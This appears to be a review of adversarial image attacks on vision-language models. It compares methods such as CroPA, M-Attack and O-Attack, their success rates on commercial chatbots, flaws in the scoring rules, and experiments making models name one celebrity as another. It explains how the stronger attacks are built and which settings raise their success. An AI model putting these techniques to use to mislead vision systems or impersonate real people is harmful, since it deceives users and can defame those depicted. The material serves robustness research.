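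The success rate varied with the target answer in ways that were hard to predict. Attacks aiming for "metaphor" succeeded in 87% of cases and those aiming for "not sure" in only 55%, although "not sure" is a much more natural reply. Luo and colleagues concluded that neither the meaning nor the length of the answer explained the results.

Yang and colleagues tested 21 one-word targets on BLIP-2, and the results suggest that a target's meaning affects the success rate, at least for weak attacks. With a single prompt, the success rates for "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish" were all around 70%, while those for "sure", "unknown" and "sorry" were 15% or below. One plausible reason is that "sure", unlike "dog", has no obvious visual form. The stronger attacks narrowed the gap but did not close it.

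All these figures come from attacks with full access to the victim model. Luo and colleagues' alterations had a success rate near zero when tried on new pictures as well as new prompts, and also when tried on models with a very different design. Even between the closely related BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, only 6% to 8% of transferred attacks produced the wanted answer.

They also ran an untargeted version, which counted as a success any text that differed from the model's answer to the original picture. The attack tuned on one prompt scored 76% for captions. But a caption can change its wording and still be correct, so telling how many of these changes were real errors would require a noise control like the one for fragile pictures.

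### Contextual injection and a failed comparison

Yang and colleagues tried to overcome the influence of an image's original content, such as a cat, by changing more than the final answer. Their contextual injection attack alters the image so that the target word, such as "dog", becomes more likely at the image positions, the prompt positions and the answer. In their main setting, these make up 36%, 24% and 40% of the loss, respectively. On BLIP-2, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack had an average success rate of 84% over the 21 target words, compared with 68% for the cross-prompt attack and 37% for tuning on one prompt. Question answering remained the hardest task, at 72%.

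They also misled BLIP-2 without changing the image, by putting a sentence before the question stating that the image showed the target. This produced the target in 74% of cases for "dog", 45% for "fish" and 11% for "unknown". BLIP-2 is so easily swayed by its prompt that it is a poor guide to how much today's products rely on an image versus the text around it. The result does show that the wording of a question can change the answer substantially, and an attacker who writes the prompt can use that.

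A year later, *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated Luo and colleagues' experiments with their cross-prompt attack, CroPA, and confirmed the main result. On OpenFlamingo, with "unknown" as the target answer, the average success rate was 77% for CroPA, 61% for an attack using ten fixed prompts and 29% for an attack using one. The repeat also found the same weaknesses, and some appeared worse. With "not sure" as the target, success on captions was 0.1%, where Luo and colleagues had reported 17%. When the prompt included two example pictures, success on captions fell from 42% to 3%, compared with a fall from 34% to 26% in the original experiments. The attack also required a lot of computation, taking more than six hours to alter 50 pictures on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

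Contextual injection did much worse when Mittal and colleagues tested it. For the target "bomb" on BLIP-2, Yang and colleagues had reported 94% for contextual injection, their own method, and 71% for the cross-prompt attack. Mittal and colleagues got 42% and 84%. Both groups used the same model and target word, so the reversal may come from differences in the code, images or settings. There is good evidence that an attack can be made to work across many prompts, but until the cause of the reversal is known, there isn't good evidence that contextual injection is the best way to do it.

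### Attacks on the encoder alone

The matching attacks on public CLIP models never use a prompt, so they can't be overfitted to one wording. The table compares them with attacks tuned through the whole model:

| | Tuned through the whole model | Tuned on the encoder alone |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The victim's internal parameters | Public models similar to the victim's encoder |
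| What the attacker aims for | Chosen words | The embedding of a picture or phrase |
| Main problem with new questions | The alteration fits the prompts used to make it | The answer may not depend on what changed |
| Transfer to other models | Mostly very poor in these tests | Good enough to mislead some commercial products |

The limit set by the perception oracle applies only to attacks that make one picture pass for another. An attack through the whole model can in principle force an answer that would be wrong for any ordinary photograph, such as "metaphor" when the question is how many cars are visible.

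In Cui and colleagues' tests, LLaVA still answered 45% of questions correctly after its encoder had almost completely failed. It may have reached some of those answers mostly from clues in the question or common knowledge rather than from the image.

Mittal and colleagues combined both approaches. In one variant, they had an image generator draw the wanted answer, moved the source picture's encoder output towards the drawing's, and then started the cross-prompt attack. On BLIP-2 this raised average success for "bomb", "very good" and "too late" by six to eight points, to between 88% and 93%. They report larger gains for "unknown" and "I am sorry", but the plain cross-prompt figures in those two comparisons exactly match their OpenFlamingo results, so these gains may come from comparing two different models.

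Their other variant matched the content that each patch of the picture passes on inside the encoder. It was meant to help with transfer to other models, and it did. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong in any way:

| Alteration computed on | Tested on | Cross-prompt attack | With encoder matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | 51% | 69% |
| BLIP-2 | LLaVA | 30% | 53% |
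| BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | 14% | 23% |
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 4% | 10% |

The 51% in the first row is consistent with the 8% that Luo and colleagues found for the same pair of models, because Luo and colleagues required the exact target text, while Mittal and colleagues counted any failure to give the correct answer. When two models share an encoder, an image altered using one often stops the other from answering correctly without making it produce the attacker's text. With encoder matching, these failures became more common in every pairing and were most common where the encoders were the same.

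The high success rates of 2024 are mainly of historical interest for closed commercial models, where attackers now rely on matching embeddings. They still indicate the risk for anyone running an open model whose parameters an attacker can download.

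## Benchmarks on commercial models: perturbation size, model and scoring rule

Most groups that attack closed commercial models now use nearly the same benchmark, but their figures are often hard to compare because a success rate depends on the scoring rule as well as on the attack and the model.

### How the benchmark works

The source images are 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Nie and colleagues paired them with 1,000 random targets from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The two images in a pair need not be related. One attack has to make a model mistake a butterfly for a person asleep among cats, and another an ostrich for a family riding an elephant. The perturbation limit is usually 16/255, and the surrogates are mostly public CLIP models.

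The victim then describes the altered picture and, separately, the unaltered target. Another language model, the judge, reads the two descriptions without seeing either picture and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues counted every score above 0.5 as a success, so for n pictures

success rate = (number of scores above 0.5) ÷ n

Random pairing stops researchers from picking easy cases, and with 1,000 pictures the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. Chance matches have little effect on the results, since the weakest attack in the comparison averaged a 0.6% success rate. But real attackers choose their own pairs, so their success rates may differ a lot from the average.

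### From M-Attack to O-Attack

M-Attack (Li and colleagues, 2025) crops a random part of the source image at each step and matches that part to the target, rather than always matching the whole image. FOA-Attack (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also matches the vectors of individual patches. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-Attack-V2, which averages over several crops at each step and adds images similar to the target as extra targets. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MPCAttack, which adds surrogates trained in other ways, for example on images without captions. O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, matches several late layers of CLIP as well as the last, uses captions of both images, and switches off random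 parts of the surrogates while it runs.

Nie and colleagues ran all five at 16/255 on ten models that they class as frontier commercial models:

| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 36.2% | 29.1% | 42.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 44.0% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 65.5% | 46.5% | 76.4% |
| MPCAttack | 64.6% | 43.5% | 76.7% |
| O-Attack | 77.1% | 77.2% | 81.6% |

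Average success more than doubled in about a year and a half, with the same budget and, for M-Attack and O-Attack, the same three surrogates. But O-Attack's improvement over the best earlier attack varied widely by model. It was 31 points on GPT-5.4, only 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and less than 2 on the Chinese model GLM-4.6V.

M-Attack's weakness turned out to lie in its random crops. CLIP's encoders cut a picture along a fixed grid, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes what falls into every patch. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured the gradients from successive steps and found them almost perpendicular, even when the crops shared most of their pixels. Much of the work at one step therefore did nothing for the next. Averaging over several crops keeps the direction they have in common and cancels part of the rest. If σ² is the variance of the gradient from a single crop, and ρ the average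 correlation between the errors of different crops, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 0.19σ², about a fifth of the variance with one crop. In the experiments, averaging and the other changes raised the cosine similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2, which is still low.

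O-Attack deals with disagreement between the surrogates too, by subtracting a penalty for variance in their similarity scores. If one altered picture has similarities to the target of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates and another has 0.7 on each, both average 0.7, but the second scores higher because its similarities don't vary. The idea is that an alteration that works evenly on all the surrogates is more likely to work on an unknown model. Switching off random parts of the surrogates has the same purpose, and adding it raised average success on six of the models from 71.2% to 81.4%.

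According to Nie and colleagues, O-Attack takes about four minutes per picture on a single consumer graphics card. On the same six models, it reached 60.0% with one surrogate and 81.4% with three. Adding a fourth surrogate raised the result by less than a percentage point.

### How much the victims differ

O-Attack's success rate on the ten commercial models ranged from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. Nie and colleagues also tested 14 other widely used models. The success rate on these averaged 81.7% and ranged from 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on the older open model LLaVA-v1.6.

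Of the 24 models, Seed 2.0 had the lowest attack success rate for all five attacks, including 12.6% for M-Attack and 23.4% for MPCAttack. Nie and colleagues don't explain why, but their sample answers suggest a possible reason. Shown a picture altered to look like a marina, Seed 2.0 described canal boats in a distorted, glitched image, and in other cases it mentioned a composite or a surreal edit. Such remarks could lower the similarity score. They would also warn a user that something was wrong with the picture, but the benchmark doesn't measure this, so an answer that names the target and calls the image manipulated can still count as a successful attack.

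In the results, "Claude 4.6" refers to Claude Sonnet 4.6, "Gemini 3.1" to a preview of the small Flash-Lite version, and "Seed 2.0" to a "lite" version. Grok is listed as 4.3 in the main results but as 4.1 Fast in the list of model identifiers. At least four of the ten "commercial" models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have publicly available weights, although the attacks did not use them. Nie and colleagues warn against applying a result for one version to others in the same family.

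### Perturbation size

For six of the ten commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Grok, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5), Nie and colleagues repeated the test with smaller budgets. The table gives average success:

| Attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 14.7% | 34.3% | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 33.2% | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 34.3% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
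| O-Attack | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Every attack does better with a larger perturbation budget, and gains more from the first increase than from the second. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 reduced M-Attack's successes by more than two thirds and O-Attack's by about two fifths. O-Attack at 8/255 still beat M-Attack at 16/255, so a better method can make up for a smaller perturbation. A perturbation size that was fairly harmless in 2025 therefore isn't necessarily harmless now.

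Success rates differ widely between victim models, which the averages do not show. O-Attack's success rate rose from 25% at 8/255 to 67% at 12/255 on Kimi K2.5, but only from 52% to 64% on GPT-5.4. M-Attack's rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 4% to 38% over the same range. The individual rates at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of 100 pictures. A difference of a few points between two models at those budgets therefore means little, but a jump of 30 or 40 points is far too large to be chance.

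Attacks with the same budget can change an image by different total amounts. At 16/255, M-Attack changed colour values by an average of 3.4% of the full scale, O-Attack by 3.7% and MPCAttack by 4.2%. Making larger changes within the budget may explain some of the newer attacks' advantage, but it can't explain most of it. At 12/255, O-Attack changed the images less than M-Attack did at 16/255, yet it succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 39.7% for M-Attack.

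Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern on older models, using 100 pictures and a looser scoring rule. M-Attack succeeded far more often on GPT-4o (26% at 4/255, 82% at 8/255 and 95% at 16/255) than on Claude 3.5 (1%, 5% and 29% at the same perturbation sizes). All of these curves describe ordinary scenes, and faces need separate measurements.

### What counts as success

The judge's instructions contain a scale. In shortened form:

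| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | Different subjects or unrelated meanings |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Same general theme, but different descriptions |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Same subject, but another perspective or missing details |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Same subject and core meaning |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Same subject, closely related descriptions |
| 1.0 | Nearly identical in meaning |

The instructions also tell the judge to ignore small details and not to mark one description down for extra information that doesn't contradict the other description.

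A threshold turns each score on this scale into a success or a failure. If four attacks score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, but the success rate is 75% with a threshold of 0.3, 50% with 0.5 and 25% with 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack that scored 0.6 counts as much as the one that scored 0.9, although the model may have got only the main subject right in the lower-scoring attack.

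Some partial matches combine the target's main subject with traces of the source image. One of O-Attack's source images showed a toy fire engine, and the target showed geese on water. GPT-5.4 described ducks in shallow water near a colourful dock, which apparently came from the toy's colours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described geese in front of a red and yellow platform or boat. With a motorboat as the source and sheep in a field as the target, Claude described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Under the judge's instructions, answers like these can earn high scores because the main animal is right. They are good enough for an attacker who only needs the model to mention sheep, but not for one who needs a believable description of a field.

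Li and colleagues published M-Attack's success on 1,000 pictures for a range of thresholds:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The rates at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 were identical, as were those at 0.6 and 0.7. The judge evidently gave only a few different scores, so a small shift in the threshold can change none of the results or a quarter of them.

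The threshold can change which attack looks better. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack, an earlier method, was slightly ahead of M-Attack at 0.3 and slightly behind at 0.5. On GPT-4o, AnyAttack's success rate fell much more steeply than M-Attack's, from 41.9% at 0.3 to 8.2% at 0.5.

Li and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't depend on similarity scores. They wrote several keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the victim model's description. In the test where M-Attack had a 95% success rate on GPT-4o, 82% of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% matched at least half and 13% matched all of them.

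Nie and colleagues varied the threshold for O-Attack and FOA-Attack on 19 models. O-Attack had higher success rates over most of the range, but many rates for both attacks approached zero at the strictest thresholds, so neither attack often makes a model describe the target in full.

### Have newer models become harder to fool?

M-Attack became known for success rates above 90%: 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In the test by Nie and colleagues it managed 29.1% on GPT-5.4. That looks like a large gain in robustness, but the two papers used different thresholds, 0.3 and 0.5. The table sets out the available results for M-Attack on OpenAI's models, all at 16/255:

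| Victim | Paper introducing | Pictures | Threshold | M-Attack's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 100 | 0.3 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 1,000 | 0.3 | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | MPCAttack | 1,000 | 0.5 | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | MPCAttack | 1,000 | 0.5 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | O-Attack | 1,000 | 0.5 | 29.1% |

The larger sample accounts for about 8 points of the fall and the stricter threshold for another 25. That leaves 32 points, about half of the total. The judge's instructions are almost word for word the same in all three papers, so they don't explain the remainder. The choice of target pictures or judge model might explain some of it. Still, two groups got similar results for GPT-4o at the same threshold, and 29.1% is well below both. GPT-5.4 is probably harder for M-Attack than GPT-4o was, although GPT-5 was, if anything, easier.

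Anthropic's models, by contrast, became more vulnerable. At a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 was 5.5% in the original paper and 3.5% when Li, Xu and colleagues repeated the test. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 42.8%. The rate on Google's models changed less, falling from between 44% and 49% on Gemini 2.0 to 38.2% on the small version of Gemini 3.1. The trend differs across the three makers, so there is no general gain in robustness.

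The most recent results follow the same pattern. Zhao, Li and colleagues ran both versions of M-Attack on newer models. On GPT-6 Astra, the original succeeded in 40% of cases and M-Attack-V2 in 60%. The success rates were almost the same on GPT-6.1 Sol, at 40% and 61%, but on Claude Sonnet 5.5 they were 85% and 97%.

These figures can't be compared directly with O-Attack's unless the threshold was the same, and this research group had used 0.3 for the original M-Attack. Even at 0.3, M-Attack had succeeded on Claude 3.5 no more than 29% of the time, so the rise to 85% is too large for a change of threshold to explain. OpenAI's newest models remain harder to attack than GPT-4o was, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded in about three cases out of five.

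The changes in GPT-5.4, whatever they were, protected it mainly against particular attack methods. O-Attack used the same three surrogates and perturbation budget as M-Attack and reached a success rate of 77.2%. If an old attack succeeds less often, that is weak evidence of robustness as long as researchers can restore most of its success by computing the perturbation differently.

### The same attack under other rules

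Success rates reported by different groups can vary widely when several test conditions change at once. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested M-Attack on GPT-4o with 100 pictures and short written descriptions as targets, using GPT-4 as the judge. At 16/255, GPT-4o reported the target in 47% of cases and misread the picture in some way in 87%. At 8/255, with a third as many optimisation steps, the figures were 4% and 32%. Li and colleagues had reported 82% for the same attack on the same model at 8/255. The number of steps, the targets and the scoring all differed, so the effect of each is unknown, but the gap between 4% and 82% is large enough that success rates should be quoted with their test conditions.

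Li, Xu and colleagues found another large drop in targeted success when they replaced the standard photographs with 1,000 from Flickr30K, which has five human-written captions per picture. They used these captions for scoring instead of the victim model's own description of the target. M-Attack's targeted success on GPT-4o fell from 57.6% to 9.7%, and MPCAttack's fell from 78.4% to 23.2%.

They suggest that a model's description may not cover everything in the human captions. That alone should have raised untargeted success, because an untargeted attack succeeds in these tests when the description's similarity to the source reference is below 0.5, and stricter references make low scores more likely. Untargeted success on GPT-4o did rise slightly for two weak attacks, but for M-Attack it fell from 91.7% to 36.6%. The alterations themselves must have worked less well on these photographs, which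 fits the earlier finding on classifiers that the choice of source image can matter a great deal.

The untargeted figures for Claude 3.5 need a similar check. On the standard photographs, M-Attack produced the target in 3.5% of cases but counted as an untargeted success in 53.2%. AnyAttack and another weak method, which had rates of 13% or less on GPT-4o, reached 42% and 36% on Claude 3.5. A good part of the 53.2% may therefore reflect captions that vary on their own or that almost any noise would change. The comparison lacks the noise control needed to settle this.

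### Questions instead of captions

A caption tests whether the model reports the target's main subject. Users usually ask something more specific. To see whether the alterations also affect answers to questions, Nie and colleagues took 300 source images and their questions from VQA v2.0, a standard set of questions about photographs, and altered each picture to match an unrelated one. They scored the answers against the correct answers for the source. Average accuracy on six commercial models:

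| Pictures | Accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60.7% | 50.3% |
| M-Attack | 29.3% | 23.1% |
| MPCAttack | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| O-Attack | 16.1% | 12.1% |

O-Attack removed nearly three quarters of the models' accuracy and lowered it on all six. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, already low at 45.2% on unaltered pictures, fell to 7.4%.

This is evidence that the attack disrupts the model, not that the attacker can control its answer. Suppose the source shows a red bus, the target shows a marina, and the question is what colour the bus is. "Blue", "white" and "there is no bus" are all wrong for the source, so they lower the accuracy equally. The test doesn't check whether the attacker could have predicted the answer. Any of the three would satisfy an attacker who wants to make the model useless on certain pictures, but an attacker who needs it to say "blue" learns very little from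 the 16.1%.

Li, Xu and colleagues came closer to testing control. They used MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and asked a question about the altered picture for which the correct answer for the target was "yes". MPCAttack had a success rate of 63.4% on GPT-4o, 36.0% on GPT-5, 36.1% on Gemini 2.0 and 10.0% on Claude 3.5, an average of 36.4%. With captions, its average on the same four models was 63.4%. The comparison is rough because the photographs differed, and a model may say "yes" for reasons unrelated to the attack. But the drop on GPT-5, from 88.0% to 36.0%, suggests that getting a model to mention the target's subject is easier than getting it to confirm a particular fact about the target.

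When a question is open-ended, the attacker has to make the model give one particular answer out of a practically unlimited number. *Omni-Attack*, by Hu, Yu and colleagues, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, covers attacks on closed models that are asked such questions. Nie and colleagues did not include it among the six attacks they compared with O-Attack, so the benchmark figures above don't measure how well it controls an answer.

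### Reasoning effort

Many commercial models let users set how much the model reasons before it answers. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack and MPCAttack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five settings, from no reasoning to extra-high effort. More reasoning did not consistently lower the attacks' success rate on either model. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded in 64% of cases without reasoning and in 70% with high effort. For one altered picture, GPT-5.5 resisted the attack when it answered directly but described the target when it reasoned first.

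Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning can even amplify the errors, but their evidence for this is weak. If the test used about 100 pictures, as the whole-number percentages suggest, each rate has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and a difference of 6 may be chance. There is much better evidence that reasoning provides no dependable protection, because Li and colleagues had already found the same with older models and M-Attack. At a threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on o1 and 95% on GPT-4o; 35% on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and 37% without; and 81% on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 and 78% on the ordinary version.

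Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text and share their image-processing parts with the versions that don't reason. If the encoder represents an altered image as a marina, reasoning in text won't recover the original scene. Some newer models can also reason over the image, for example by cropping it or zooming in, which lets them process the pixels again. This may help less than hoped, because M-Attack and its successors already optimise their alterations on random crops.

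## Who can be mistaken for whom: experiments with public figures

The benchmark attacks on commercial models try to make the model describe one everyday scene as another, and they usually count as successful if the description matches the target's main subject. Making a model mistake one person for another is a stricter test. "A man in a suit" may fit both the source and the target, so the attack fully succeeds only if the model gives the target's name.

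### Ninety altered portraits

Zhang and colleagues ran this test with ten public figures: the musicians Taylor Swift, Shakira, Beyoncé and Kanye West, the actors Jackie Chan, Shah Rukh Khan, Deepika Padukone and Samuel L. Jackson, and Donald Trump and Elon Musk. They altered a photograph of each person nine times, once to match each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. The budget was 8/255. They then asked four models to identify the person shown. The table gives the results as counts out of 90:

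| Model | Named the target | Failed to name the true person | Failed to name either | Still named the true person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 49 (54.4%) | 86 (95.6%) | 37 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 44 (48.9%) | 79 (87.8%) | 35 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32 (35.6%) | 86 (95.6%) | 54 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 (22.2%) | 76 (84.4%) | 56 | 14 |

Grok failed to identify the true person in 86 of the 90 pictures and named the target in 49, so the other 37 were partial successes, in which the true person was hidden but the target was not named. Gemini missed the true person in 76 pictures and named the target in 20, which makes 56 partial successes. Llama missed the true person as often as Grok did but named the target much less often, so one rate is a poor predictor of the other.

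A partial success may be another celebrity's name, a description of a stranger or a refusal to answer. Zhang and colleagues report only the two rates, so we don't know how common each outcome is. Any of these answers helps an attacker who wants to stop a model from recognising Taylor Swift, but not one who wants to link her to a scandal.

The hiding rates may overstate the attack's effect because Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each model named the ten people in unaltered photographs. If a model recognised only eight of them, it would fail on 18 of the 90 pictures, or 20%, without any attack. This problem hardly affects the targeted rates.

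The sample is also small. If the 90 pictures were independent, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 5 points, but nine pictures start from each photograph, so the error is probably larger. The 5-point gap between Grok and Qwen is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while the 32-point gap between Grok and Gemini on the same pictures is probably real.

### Why hiding is easier than imposing

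Imagine that a model scores a picture against a list of names and gives the name with the highest score. To hide person A, an attacker needs any other name to score higher than A. To impose person B, the attacker needs B to score higher than every other name on the list. In this invented example, the attack has moved the picture a good way towards B:

| Name | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
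| A (source) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| B (target) | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| C (someone else) | 0.18 | 0.26 |

An attack on a photograph of A can stop the model from naming A but lead it to name C instead of the target, B. This can happen if C often appears with the same hairstyle, clothes or stage lighting as B in the target photograph, because a CLIP embedding covers the whole scene. A chatbot doesn't choose from a list of names as CLIP does here, but hiding A and making the chatbot name B are still different goals.

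Face recognition researchers call hiding a person's identity "dodging" and imposing another person's identity "impersonation". *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) explains that dodging usually results in an unknown or incorrect identity that the attacker did not choose.

The gap between causing any misidentification and causing the intended one can widen when an altered picture is shown to a different model. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, used one recogniser to compute 10,000 altered face pictures and showed them to a second one with a different design. The second recogniser misclassified most of them but identified none as the target. In the experiment with public figures, by contrast, 145 of the 360 answers named the target. Matching embeddings on several CLIP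 models seems to transfer an identity much better than the older method of tuning the picture to one recogniser's output.

Hiding someone's identity is sometimes harder than impersonating someone else. Many face-recognition systems compare two photographs and accept a match if the similarity is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, and an altered picture of A has a similarity of 0.35 to B and 0.50 to A's own photograph, the system will accept it as either person. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) cites earlier evidence that attacks with a high success rate at impersonation can have a low one at hiding, and warns that someone could still find the original person among the two closest matches. The attackers in *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) managed some impersonations but no evasions, because the system also had their own faces on file. A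 chatbot that answers with a single name can't match an altered picture to two people at once.

### Larger changes and more steps

Zhang and colleagues also varied the perturbation limit and the number of optimisation steps. Targeted success was close to zero on all four models at 4/255, and much higher at 16/255 than at 8/255. Faces seem to need larger changes than ordinary scenes, though the evidence comes from studies with different methods, models and scoring rules. On ordinary scenes, M-Attack had reached 26% success on GPT-4o at 4/255. These results cover only targeted success, so a change of 4/255 may still be enough to stop a model from recognising someone.

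Most of the gain from more computation came in the first 10,000 steps, and going from 15,000 to 20,000 added at most two or three percentage points. Success against Llama kept rising slightly throughout, while success against Gemini peaked at 10,000 steps and then fell a little. Zhang and colleagues attribute that fall to the alteration fitting CLIP's embedding space at the expense of transfer. An attacker who keeps to 8/255 therefore gains little from a longer run, but might gain from replacing plain projected gradient descent with a newer method.

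Specialised face recognisers also react strongly to the size of the change. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, tested a standard transfer attack that tries to hide a person. They scored it twice, first by shrinking the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size, as most research does, and then by finding, straightening and cropping the face, as real systems do:

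| Budget | Hidden, whole photograph | Hidden, cropped face |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 16/255 | 59.6% | 37.4% |
| 32/255 | 96.3% | 91.1% |

At 8/255, the alteration almost never hid the person from these recognisers, while the four chatbots failed to name the true person in at least 84% of cases. This nearly thirtyfold difference in failure rates overstates how much more robust the recognisers are, because they had to match the altered picture to an unaltered copy of the same photograph, which is much easier than naming someone from memory. But training on faces alone probably helps too, since a recogniser learns to ignore clothing and background.

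### Does CLIP know whose face it is?

An alteration computed on CLIP can impose a person's identity only if CLIP's embeddings encode that identity. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP could identify people by having it choose from 1,000 names. They compared up to 30 photographs of each person with captions such as "a photo of [name]". CLIP's answer was the name that ranked first for the most photographs. They did this with 21 caption wordings and counted a person as known if at least one wording gave the right name.

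Hintersdorf and colleagues first tested three CLIP models on people who appeared fewer than 300 times in a training set of 400 million pictures. Each model identified more than 69% of them, and larger models identified more. None of the models correctly named any of the eight people missing from the training data. To control how often each person appeared, they also trained their own models on 2.8 million pictures. These models identified more than 95% of the people who appeared 75 times, about two thirds of those who appeared ten times and a quarter of those who appeared once.

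The results show that CLIP links names to faces after very few examples, but not that it can reliably name someone from a single photograph, because the scoring was lenient, with 30 photographs and 21 attempts per person. The ten public figures are among the most photographed people in the world, so the surrogates could almost certainly recognize all of them.

CLIP can recognise a face without separating it from the things that usually appear with it. Hintersdorf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one unit inside CLIP responds to pictures of Jesus Christ and also to crosses and crowns of thorns. If CLIP represents Taylor Swift partly through microphones and sequins, an altered picture can move closer to "Taylor Swift" in CLIP's representation without picking up many of her facial features.

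A model also can't name a target it has never learned to recognise, however well the alteration works, unless the name appears elsewhere in the conversation. The source can be anyone, so an attacker can try to pass off a private person as a celebrity but can hardly do the reverse. The experiment didn't test whether the success of a targeted attack depends on how famous the target is, because all ten people in it were extremely famous.

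### Gender, race and the choice of photograph

Zhang and colleagues averaged the targeted rates over the four models and grouped the pairs by the gender of the source and target. The public figures were four women and six men. A target was easier to reach from a source of the same gender. Men were easier targets than women whatever the source's gender, and the rate was lowest, at 23%, when the source was a man and the target was a woman.

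The comparison by race and ethnicity covered three White, three Black and two South Asian celebrities, and left out two people who were each the only member of their group. Targeted attacks succeeded 62% of the time both among the White celebrities and among the South Asian ones, and attacks between these two groups also worked well. The success rate was never higher than 29% when the source or target was Black.

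These figures are less reliable than they look. The South Asian result is based on two pictures, one of Shah Rukh Khan altered to match Deepika Padukone and one of Padukone altered to match Khan. Four models gave eight answers in total, five of which (62%) named the target. In both pictures, the source and target also differ in gender, which made attacks less successful on average.

Zhang and colleagues say the racial groups are too small for statistically meaningful conclusions. They add that pose, facial angle, composition and skin tone may explain the differences. For example, if the photographs of Musk and Trump both show a man in a suit facing the camera, the attack has less to change than it does between a stage performance and a studio portrait.

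A larger study would need several photographs of each person, with similar poses, lighting, clothing and backgrounds across the groups. It should test every pair in both directions, since Musk may pass for Swift more easily than Swift for Musk. It should also record whether each model recognises the unaltered photographs. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 62% from one of 29%, researchers would need about 35 independent pairs of each kind, or 140 people in all if nobody appears in two pairs. Telling 50% from 40% would take nearly 400 pairs of each kind.

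### Evidence from face recognition

Face-recognition researchers studied impersonation long before chatbots could describe pictures, including with attackers who wore specially printed glasses. The study by Li, Khalil and colleagues comes closest to the larger design in the number of people. They attacked a recogniser that sorts faces into 2,622 celebrities, had full access to it, and measured how much a picture had to change before the recogniser named the target. If a picture has M colour values and rⱼ is the change to value j, their measure is

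σ = √[(r₁² + … + r_M²) / M]

on the scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows a σ of at most 8. Li, Khalil and colleagues found the noise easy to see when σ was above 2.

The size of the change needed to pass one person off as another depended on both the source picture and the target. A photograph of the writer Michael Crichton passed for the actor A.J. Buckley with a σ of 0.88 but needed 2.26 to pass for the actor Boris Kodjoe. With σ limited to 2, Abbie Cornish's picture could pass for 58% of the other celebrities, Aaron Yoo's for 17.7% and A.R. Rahman's for 6.5%.

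The researchers sorted some of the celebrities by apparent gender, age and skin colour, and kept only those whose labels they all agreed on. Three groups had 100 people each, and the group of young Black men had 69. With σ limited to 1.5, young White men successfully impersonated each other in 25.65% of cases, compared with 10.4% for random pairs of celebrities. With a limit of 2, they succeeded in about 40% of attempts to impersonate women or older men, but only 31.85% of attempts to impersonate Black men.

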